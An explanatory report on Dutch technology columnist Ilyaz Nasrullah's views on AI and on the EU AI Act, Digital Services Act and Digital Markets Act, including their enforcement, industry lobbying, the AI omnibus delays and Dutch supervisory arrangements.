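# Ilyaz Nasrullah on the EU AI Act and European tech regulation

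## Who is Ilyaz Nasrullah, and which European laws are at issue?

Ilyaz Nasrullah is a Dutch digital strategist who writes a technology column for the national daily newspaper *Trouw*. He also made "Welkom in de AI-fabriek" ("Welcome to the AI factory"), a podcast and essay series about artificial intelligence. Three European laws govern much of the technology in his field. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers illegal content, transparency and risks to society on online platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, limits how the largest platforms may use their market power.

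### Career and publications

Nasrullah is an adviser who helps start-ups, large companies and governments with digital strategy and innovation, according to *ir. Ilyaz Nasrullah*, his profile at the speakers' bureau Speakers Academy ("ir." is a Dutch engineering title). He has also worked with universities and held technical and management roles, according to *Ilyaz Nasrullah* from DEN, the Dutch knowledge institute for culture and digital transformation. He sits on DEN's supervisory board and on the board of Cybersoek, an Amsterdam organisation that teaches digital skills.

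The bureau offers several standing lectures by him. One is a workshop in which participants act as an algorithm before he explains how algorithmic decision-making works. Others cover human-centred innovation and what Big Tech, the largest and mostly American technology companies, leaves out when it talks about AI. Clients have also asked him for talks on addiction to dating apps, the literary side of video games, and pitfalls in policy on a European decentralised identity. The last is the only European policy topic on the bureau's list, and it falls mainly under a separate EU regulation on digital identity.

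In 2025 he spoke at the Erasmus Data Summit in Rotterdam. The Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics (ECDA) lists him in a session with Gabriele Jacobs, a professor of organisational behaviour, and Manon den Dunnen, a specialist in new technology at the Dutch police. On its page *Ilyaz Nasrullah*, PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition of public organisations that wants an internet built on public values, announces him for its 2026 conference.

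He also wrote the book *Dit is AI* ("This is AI"). allai.events' *BOOKTALK || THIS IS AI*, a listing for an evening in Amsterdam on 8 October 2026, presents the book as an attack on a myth sustained by financial speculation, flawed science and naïve government policy. According to the listing, the myth harms people in the Global South and citizens caught up in automated government mistrust. The listing is publicity, and it names no government or law when it mentions naïve policy.

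No column, essay, podcast episode or chapter of the book was available for this report. It relies on the profiles, the lecture descriptions, two short quotations from Nasrullah on DEN's page and the publicity for the book talk. This material doesn't give the column's starting year or frequency, or the dates, outlet or number of parts of "Welkom in de AI-fabriek".

### His view of innovation

Nasrullah considers innovation useful and necessary but, according to PublicSpaces, he disputes the tacit assumption that all innovation is by definition progress. His stated aim is to deploy technology so that it works for everyone.

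In his lecture on human-centred innovation, Nasrullah reasons that if people need the term at all, most innovation must centre on something else. He then discusses research in which that something is often efficiency, and compares examples of innovation built around systems with examples built around people. The term is weak evidence for his claim, because designers also use "human-centred" to name a working method that starts with interviews and user tests. The claim therefore depends on the research, but Speakers Academy does not name the studies.

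Nasrullah says digital transformation changes how cultural organisations earn money and is hard to carry out. On DEN's page, he says this raises the question of "how to ensure that the changes benefit everyone, including the creators". He is concerned with how the gains are distributed, since a new technology can increase the total gain and still leave the people who made the work worse off.

He does not reject whole technologies on these grounds. The algorithm workshop is meant to teach people when they can use automated decision-making and when they certainly should not. Someone who judges technologies by their particular uses might want stricter laws, but might equally put more hope in better government purchasing or in engineers with different priorities.

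### The AI Act

All three laws are EU regulations, so they apply in every member state without first being written into national law. One company can be subject to all three. Google's search engine is subject to the DSA and the DMA, and its Gemini models to the AI Act.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to "providers", who put an AI system on the European market under their own name, and "deployers", the companies and public bodies that use one in their work. An American or Chinese provider that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or solely for scientific research. It takes its method from product safety law, with heavier duties for uses that could do more harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually describes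 the result as four tiers.

The Act prohibits uses in the top tier, such as social scoring. A city may not rate residents on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated matter because of a low rating. The list adopted in 2024 also includes manipulation that causes significant harm, emotion recognition at work and in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

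The tier below these covers high-risk systems, which are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection under EU law, such as many medical devices, or because it serves a listed purpose in a sensitive area, including education, hiring, essential services, policing, migration and justice.

If software helps a municipality decide who is entitled to welfare, its provider must run a risk management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its output. The provider then assesses its own compliance, and for most of the listed areas the Act does not require an outside body to check that assessment. The municipality must assess the effect on fundamental rights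 before it first uses the software. After that, it must assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the software. An applicant who is seriously harmed by the decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

A provider whose system appears on the list may exempt it from the high-risk tier by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. The provider has to document that conclusion, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, delays and narrows some of the Act's duties.

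The third tier requires transparency. A company that puts a chatbot on its website must make sure visitors know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk, and the Act adds almost nothing to the laws that already applied to it.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because they can do many different tasks and their risk can't be judged from a single use. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training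 has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of most other duties, including those for general-purpose models, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is generally the lower of the two amounts.

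### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has applied in full since February 2024. It covers online intermediaries with users in the EU, from hosting companies to marketplaces, social media and search engines. It regulates how these services must handle illegal content, which other European and national laws define. A hosting service is not liable for illegal material stored by its users if it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. It must give people a way to report content and explain its decisions to users whose posts it removes. Online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, must also handle complaints about such decisions, disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and refrain from showing minors advertising based on profiling. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly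 users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as damage to elections, public health or the wellbeing of children. They must also take measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission enforces these extra duties, and national coordinators supervise smaller services. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million. In November 2026 Sofie Bancken wrote, in The Firewall's *Big Tech niet langer immuun* ("Big Tech no longer immune"), that the large companies do everything they can to escape the law, with support from the American government, but that recent rulings point to strict enforcement.

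### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, is an unusual competition law because it sets out in advance what a small group of "gatekeepers" must and must not do. In an ordinary competition case, the authority has to define a market and prove that a company abused its dominance there, which can take many years. Under the DMA, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service such as an app store, search engine or social network with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company can contest the presumption. The Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023, and added Booking in May 2024. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, or combine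 personal data from its different services without the user's consent. It must let users remove preinstalled apps and, on a phone's operating system, install other app stores. It must also let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Only the Commission can enforce the DMA, although national competition authorities can help it investigate. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach within eight years. The first fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. If a gatekeeper breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can also forbid acquisitions for a time or, if no equally effective remedy exists, order the company to sell part of its business.

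## Does Nasrullah think the European rules are adequate?

Nasrullah's profiles and the published accounts of his appearances contain no verdict on whether the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA is adequate. His columns in *Trouw* are the most likely place to find one. Two appearances in Rotterdam in 2025 come closest to the subject. In May he objected to how Meta planned to train its chatbot, and in June he sat on a panel that discussed the DSA.

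### Meta's use of public posts

On 27 May 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began training its chatbot on Europeans' public posts and photos. The company said this would help the chatbot understand European languages and cultures. Shortly before, Nasrullah discussed the plan in an interview shown on the Dutch public broadcaster's evening news. According to ECDA's *Is your public post really public?* (2025), he argued that public posts reflect private aspects of people's lives, and that users had not meaningfully consented to Meta building a commercial product from them.

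European law does not always require consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company can instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if it needs the data for that purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Meta relied on this ground and let users object through a form. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training. In the same preliminary ruling, it found no breach of the DMA's limits on combining personal data, reasoning that Meta was not linking an individual user's Facebook and Instagram data. The AI Act requires Meta to publish a summary of its training content, but not to get consent from the people who wrote it.

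Anyone who shares Nasrullah's objection therefore has to dispute the court's reading or ask for a stricter law. ECDA does not report him proposing a remedy, and it mentions none of these laws.

Meta's defenders can answer that users chose to make their posts public and could object. But someone who posted a holiday photo in 2012 agreed to let strangers look at it, and could hardly have had a chatbot in mind. The objection form also does little for people who appear in someone else's photos. Asking everyone for permission first would address these concerns, but far fewer people would probably take part, and speakers of smaller languages might get a worse chatbot.

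### The DSA and the universities

The June panel was about universities' dependence on technology companies. Nasrullah spoke alongside Rob Elsinga of Microsoft, Henriette Cramer, founder of PaperMoon AI, and Wout van Wijngaarden, chief information officer of Erasmus University Rotterdam. All four agreed that public values, transparency and academic freedom should guide digital decisions, according to ECDA's *Academic Autonomy in the Digital Age* (2025). The organisers' summary adds that European regulations like the DSA help safeguard these values, though geopolitical tensions remain a concern.

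The remark about the DSA is the closest thing to a judgment on any of the three laws, but it is weak evidence of what Nasrullah thinks. ECDA does not attribute it to any speaker, and a law can help without being enough. The summary also had to suit both a columnist and a Microsoft executive, so it is likely to be mild.

The DSA does little about one of the universities' main worries, that they will become locked in to one supplier and lose control of their data. Another EU law, the Data Act of 2023, deals with switching between cloud providers. The panel mostly proposed practical remedies, such as buying as a sector, using open-source software and working with European cloud companies. It considered complete independence from Big Tech unrealistic.

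### How capable, and how dangerous, is AI?

Nasrullah's general view of AI is better documented. In its description of his lecture on what Big Tech leaves out, Speakers Academy notes that the companies warn of human extinction while competing fiercely with one another, and also promise a glorious future. Nasrullah thinks neither vision makes sense. He calls AI impressive but much dumber than his audience thinks.

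The description is undated and presents the excitement over ChatGPT as the occasion for the lecture. AI has improved enormously since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. Few people in a lay audience would have expected that, so "dumber than you think" is no longer a fair description of AI, at least in mathematics.

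It is more convincing as a warning about reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, their average fell to 86%. Nasrullah's lecture aims to help people decide whether to use ChatGPT for a task, and for that they need to know about such failures more than about the best result a model has ever achieved.

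His dismissal of extinction risk is harder to defend. A company may think the technology is dangerous and still race to build it, because it expects a less careful competitor to do so otherwise. The companies' rivalry therefore doesn't show that they disbelieve their own warnings, if that is what he means. People who worry about extinction usually count this rivalry as part of the danger. The two visions are also compatible, since a technology powerful enough to cure most diseases might be powerful enough to do irreparable harm if people lost control of it.

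The warnings also come from people outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Such figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and most of the researchers invited did not respond. Still, the figures make it hard to treat the whole idea as a sales pitch. The argument is also about future systems, so the mistakes of present ones don't refute it.

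This disagreement bears on the AI Act. The code of practice for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense might regard that as wasted effort, but could still take seriously the cyberattacks and harmful manipulation that the code also covers.

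### An algorithm for welfare fraud

Nasrullah's workshop on algorithmic decisions is closer to the Act's main concern. He teaches a criterion there for when to use such systems, but Speakers Academy does not say what it is. PublicSpaces reports that he wants technology that works for everyone, and he contrasts innovation for systems with innovation for people. Both ideas suggest a criterion. The comparison below applies them to an algorithm that selects welfare recipients for fraud checks. It is an inference from his principles, and he might judge the case differently.

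Under the AI Act, a model that the municipality uses to select people counts as AI if it has learned from past investigations, but a list of rules that officials wrote by hand, such as "check everyone who moved house three times last year", generally does not, even if it selects the same people. A learned model would ordinarily be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or to reclaim them. The supplier could not avoid this classification by arguing that the model only prepares the work of a human investigator, because the model profiles people.

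Some versions would be illegal. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission gives as an example of social scoring a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from unrelated facts, such as the nationality of someone's spouse or their behaviour on social media.

The usual high-risk duties apply to a model that avoids such data. The supplier must also state how accurate the model is, and the municipality must register its use of the system in an EU database. The municipality's assessment of fundamental rights must describe which groups could be harmed and what it will do if that happens. (The AI omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.) But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the municipality does not have to show that the algorithm works better than checking people at random.

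Suppose a city has 10,000 welfare recipients, 300 of whom have seriously broken the rules, and enough staff for 1,000 checks a year. Random selection would find about 30 of the 300. A model three times as good would find 90, a large gain in efficiency, but the city would still investigate 910 people who had done nothing seriously wrong, compared with 970 under random selection.

Those 910 would also no longer be a random group. With random checks, a given person's chance of being checked five years in a row is one in 100,000. If the model gives weight to lasting circumstances, such as debt or living alone, the same blameless person could be checked every year.

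A test based on Nasrullah's principles would assess what these people get in return and whether the city could put the same data to better use. In 2021 the Dutch Labour Inspectorate estimated that about 35% of households entitled to social assistance did not claim it. A model built to find these households would use similar information and help people who are now missing out, but it would count as a failure if judged by money saved.

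The principle does not settle the matter by itself. Other poor people also have an interest in effective checks, because fraud takes money from a scheme they depend on. Human investigators have prejudices too, and a city can measure a model's bias more easily than a caseworker's.

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* described the experiment in June 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city corrected for this, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did not outperform caseworkers. Amsterdam then abandoned it. The city had done much of the testing that the AI Act requires, but the Act probably would not have forced it to stop. Amsterdam based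 that decision on whether the system was worth having at all, which is the question Nasrullah's principles raise.

### European digital identity

Speakers Academy gives only the topic of Nasrullah's talk on European decentralised identity, so his objections to the policy are unknown. The policy, a 2024 regulation, requires every member state to offer its residents a digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official documents such as a driving licence or diploma. Its owner can show one fact from a document without revealing the rest, for instance that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

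Researchers and privacy groups have pointed out several problems with decentralised wallets. "Decentralised" means that people keep the documents on their own phones, but governments still issue them, approve the wallets and decide which organisations to trust. The wallets also depend on phone software that comes mostly from Apple and Google. Control therefore moves elsewhere, partly to the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

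The wallet may also lead more companies to ask for proof of identity they don't need, because giving it takes a single tap. The regulation requires companies to register in advance what they intend to request, but this helps only if somebody checks that the requests are reasonable. It also makes the wallet voluntary and requires that people without one keep access to services. That does little to help people with few digital skills, whom Cybersoek teaches, if the counter closes or the telephone queue takes an hour.

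### Other verdicts on the AI Act

Critics who do judge the Act disagree about what is wrong with it. In the University of Amsterdam's *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), Daniel Mügge, a professor there who studies the governance of AI, discusses the objection that Europe concentrates on the individual and leaves broader social issues unaddressed. The Belgian legal scholar Nathalie Smuha set out the reasoning in *Beyond the individual* (2021). A technology can damage something that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, without harming any one person enough for them to go to court. Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law, where the public can demand information and authorities monitor damage without waiting for a victim to complain.

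Nasrullah's wish for technology that works for everyone fits well with this criticism. His objection to Meta fits less well because it is about consent, which each user gives or withholds individually. If most people clicked "agree", that objection would be much weaker, but the effects on society would be the same.

Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025), in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, are more positive about the law. They consider the European framework world-leading, but warn that European values risk losing out without strong institutions, citizen-centred design and oversight of the whole system.

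Stef van Grieken, by contrast, thinks the Act came too soon. He runs Cradle, a company that uses AI to design proteins, and in July 2025 he was one of 44 chief executives who asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years. In their letter, they complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules. The newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* contrasted his view with that of Marleen Stikker, founder of the Amsterdam research institute Waag Futurelab. In *By regulating AI we can prevent harm*, Stikker (2025) defended regulation as a means of prevention.

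The complaint about complexity has some basis. Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese AI-verordening* ("The European AI regulation"), describe how the Act became steadily more complicated after the Commission's first proposal in 2021. Much of this came from attempts to answer critics, who had objected to the definition of AI, the treatment of AI as an ordinary product and the absence of rules for generative AI. Simplifying the law could bring some of those problems back.

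Nasrullah's views on innovation address only part of van Grieken's case. If innovation isn't progress by definition, a law that slows it down doesn't necessarily do harm. But unclear rules also take up time and money at companies whose products do help people, and small companies have less of both to spare than Google or Microsoft.

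## What does he say about lobbying, enforcement and the Netherlands?

Nasrullah's book came out in September 2026, and he gave several interviews about it. The published accounts contain some general criticism of politicians and the AI industry, but don't mention lobbying in Brussels, fines for technology companies or Dutch supervisors.

### His remarks in 2026

Nasrullah argued in an August interview with HP/De Tijd, *De AI-bubbel* (2026) ("The AI bubble"), that politicians, the media and business are far too uncritical of AI. He asked whether he should stand by while hundreds of billions go into speculative technology. He didn't specify whether he meant politicians in The Hague, Brussels or elsewhere.

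The publisher describes Nasrullah's *Dit is AI* as a plea for realism and effective regulation. This is the clearest sign that he wants regulation, but the wording is the publisher's and commits him to very little, since the chief executives who wanted to delay the AI Act could also say they favour effective regulation.

On 25 September, Nasrullah dismissed a series of warnings from Silicon Valley about uncontrolled AI as inflated marketing and said the danger lies in the people behind the technology, according to NPO Radio 1's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt Ilyaz Nasrullah* ("Scaremongering about AI is unjustified", 2026).

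He gave more practical advice on 10 October, in an interview that NPO Radio 1 announced as *De valse belofte van kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026) ("The false promise of artificial intelligence"). He said the industry too easily passes its problems on to users while its own technology still falls short. He advised organisations not to use a system for a task until it is clearly reliable enough. He considers AI valuable for uses such as detecting cancer early, if people test it carefully, according to NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel, maar is volgens Ilyas Nasrullah minder intelligent* ("AI promises much but is less intelligent").

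Later that month he told a journalism trade magazine that publishers who supply AI tools often don't understand journalists' work. Helt (2026) explains in *Ilyaz Nasrullah over AI in de journalistiek* ("on AI in journalism") that the book is meant to make the public more critical of AI companies' claims.

Most of this advice is for people who use or buy AI, and they can follow it without a new law. But his complaint about the industry is also relevant to the AI Act, which places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the provider. Until those duties apply, a hospital or municipality has to rely much more on its own tests and contracts.

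### Lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add them. Its version would have required every provider of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

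Companies were already lobbying by then. In a 2022 paper for the Commission, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine revealed this in June 2023. The same month, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus and the Dutch brewer Heineken warned in an open letter that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, the French junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral.

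In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published shortly before the final negotiations, Bram Vranken (2023) accused the companies of lobbying in private to keep advanced AI unregulated. His organisation, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 97 meetings about AI that year between senior Commission officials and outside parties, 84 of them with industry. The count is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because officials also need technical information that only the developers have.

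The final Act kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. The industry therefore got part of what it wanted, with a result weaker than Parliament's version but stronger than the original proposal. In *De AI Wet* ("The AI Act"), Metikoš (2024) blames lobbying by Big Tech and Mistral for weakening the law. He cites Vranken's article, so the two are not independent sources.

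OpenAI's conduct complicates the idea that warnings about AI are marketing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models, and later that month he signed a statement on the risk of extinction. He was mainly talking about future models, so these public warnings can be consistent with the company playing down danger to a regulator, although a sceptic can point to the contrast. Someone can believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much more capable successor might not be.

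### The delay of the AI Act

The 44 chief executives who asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay mostly ran European companies, including Airbus, Philips, Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. They wanted to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, due a month later, and those for high-risk systems. The introduction to Stikker's article calls the executives heads of big tech companies, which is misleading if readers think of Google or Meta.

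A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out any pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which included a delay for high-risk systems. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the AI omnibus |
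|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions adopted in 2024 | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Rules for new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
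| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

All the duties in the table except the last two therefore apply as of December 2026. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

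The executives got a delay of 16 months for the listed areas and 12 for products, but none for general-purpose models. Their letter may have helped, but the Commission also had a practical reason to delay, because the European technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were running late. The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were finished. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so another late standard won't automatically cause another delay.

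The package also softens the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI, and it extends some of the concessions for small businesses to companies with up to about 750 employees. AI in machinery will mostly fall under the EU regulation on machines. The Commission also wanted to drop the requirement that companies register systems they themselves had exempted from the high-risk tier, but Parliament and the member states kept it. Registration lets outsiders see who has used the exemption.

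The new ban followed a scandal around the start of 2026, when users of X used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The omnibus made the Act stricter on this point but delayed much of the rest.

The Commission sees simplification as a way to help European companies compete. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in her State of the Union speech in September 2026 that 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. Minutes later she announced a new law to protect children online, as Scott (2026) describes in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*. The €17 billion covers all 12 proposals, several of them unrelated to technology, so it doesn't measure what the AI omnibus saves.

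For job applicants, the delay could also last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems that are on the market before the starting date, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. A company that begins selling hiring software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the duties for that version. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

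A second package, the Digital Omnibus, would change the EU's privacy and data rules. Ot van Daalen, a Dutch lawyer, accepts that Europe has fallen behind the United States and China in AI. But in *Europa moet uit het AI-slop* ("Europe must get out of the AI slop"), Van Daalen (2026) argues that the package mainly shows that Brussels struggles to develop a vision for the future.

Parliament's lead negotiator on the Digital Omnibus is Aura Salla, a Finnish member who was Meta's head of EU affairs until 2023. Columnist Hans Stegeman wrote in Vrij Nederland's *Om te kunnen concurreren maakt Europa zichzelf kapot* (2026) ("To compete, Europe is destroying itself") that she reported no conflict of interest and sees none. She drafts the amendments from which Parliament negotiates, on rules that matter a great deal to Meta, though her old job doesn't prove that she favours the company, and the other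 members can vote her text down. Voxeurop's *How Big Tech made itself virtually untouchable in Europe* makes the broader accusation that the technology giants seem to be above the law partly because they helped create it.

### Fines under the DMA and DSA

By the end of 2025 the Commission had issued three fines under these two laws.

The two fines under the DMA date from April 2025. Apple received a €500 million fine for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta received a €200 million fine for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription, without offering a free version that used less of their data. Each fine was less than 0.2% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, far below the maximum.

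The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 after a two-year investigation, partly because X let anyone buy the blue check mark that used to show it had verified an account. The Commission considered this deceptive. X also kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

Counting only fines would miss some results of the Commission's decisions, because some changed products without a fine. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. In March 2025 the Commission set out how Apple must let other companies' watches and headphones work with the iPhone.

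Members of the European Parliament want faster action. In September 2026 they demanded that the Commission force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms, according to Digital Journal's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026). A fine alone doesn't guarantee that change.

Belle Beems, who teaches European competition law in Leiden, said on Dutch radio that the main problem is enforcement rather than a lack of legislation (Universiteit Leiden, *Big Tech needs tougher enforcement of regulations*, 2026). Two common explanations for weak enforcement are that too many authorities share the work and that politicians are afraid of the United States.

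*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) gives evidence for the first. It counts 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them under 597 overlapping mandates. TikTok's recommendation system alone falls under four laws with different regulators and conflicting deadlines. In 2024 the German privacy authorities issued 416 fines and the Spanish authority 281, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

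These figures on fines concern privacy law, and many small fines may achieve less than one large one. The number of authorities also explains little about the DMA, which only the Commission enforces. If the Commission is slow to enforce it, the cause must be something else, such as too few staff, long legal procedures or political pressure.

Riekeles and Ryan (2025), in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, accuse the Commission of failing to apply its technology laws, or delaying them, for fear of offending Donald Trump. The US has put real pressure on the EU. American officials have called the European rules "foreign censorship" (International Bar Association, *Defending democracy*), and in December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. But the Commission fined Apple and Meta during Trump's second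 term, and it fined X less than three weeks after Riekeles and Ryan's article appeared. The accusation of delay is therefore more plausible than the claim that the Commission doesn't apply the laws at all.

### Dutch policy and supervisors

If Nasrullah meant the Dutch government when he called politics uncritical, some evidence supports him. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and policy, counted 433 AI systems in central government. Government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% were in the public register of algorithms. The government had been more careful about chatbots. At the end of 2023 it told civil servants that, in principle, they should not use services such as ChatGPT without a government contract, but it relaxed this policy in 2025.

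In December 2025 the Dutch cabinet supported simplifying the EU's digital rules but opposed further delay of the AI Act. It couldn't block the omnibus by itself, because member states decide on such laws by qualified majority.

Sonny Spek, a local politician, thinks Dutch politicians hardly take AI seriously. In *Wij worden overbodig* ("We are becoming superfluous"), he says members of parliament laughed when Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, raised AI's consequences in a major debate. Spek expects AI to outgrow human abilities and fears for democracy if people become economically unnecessary. Nasrullah thinks people overestimate AI, so the two would probably want politicians to worry about different things. Spek also describes a cabinet paper from late 2026 as the first real Dutch vision on AI, although an earlier cabinet published one on generative AI in January 2024.

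Dutch supervisors of the AI Act need a national law to give them their powers. Member states had to appoint their supervisors by 2 August 2025. The Dutch government missed that deadline and put its implementation bill out for public consultation in April 2026. After consultation, a Dutch bill needs advice from the Council of State and approval by both houses of parliament.

The plan builds on advice from November 2024 and divides the work among existing authorities:

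- The data protection authority (AP) would supervise most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education and welfare, and would have a central role in enforcing the prohibitions.
- The financial market authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) would cover financial services, such as software that judges who can get a loan.
- The inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) would share critical infrastructure with the transport inspectorate and coordinate the whole system with the AP.
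- The inspectorates that already check products such as medical devices and toys would also check the AI in them.

A municipality that uses a welfare algorithm would thus deal mainly with the AP, which already enforces privacy law there. Sector specialists know how a system can go wrong in practice, but a company that sells the same software to banks and employers could face two authorities that interpret the rules differently. The AI omnibus gives some of the work to the Commission's AI Office, which will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would largely handle complaints about Google's Gemini chatbot, for example.

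The Netherlands was also late with the DSA. The competition and consumer authority (ACM) received full powers to enforce that law in February 2025, a year after the law began to apply in full. In January 2026 the ACM opened an investigation into whether the gaming platform Roblox does enough to protect children.

Citizens can sometimes go to court instead of waiting for a supervisor to act. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta before the Amsterdam District Court. Under the DSA, very large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Meta offered one, but its apps kept switching users back to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

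The AP can also use privacy law against some practices that the AI Act prohibits. In September 2024 it fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a facial recognition database from photographs it had scraped from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable, so the AP said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.
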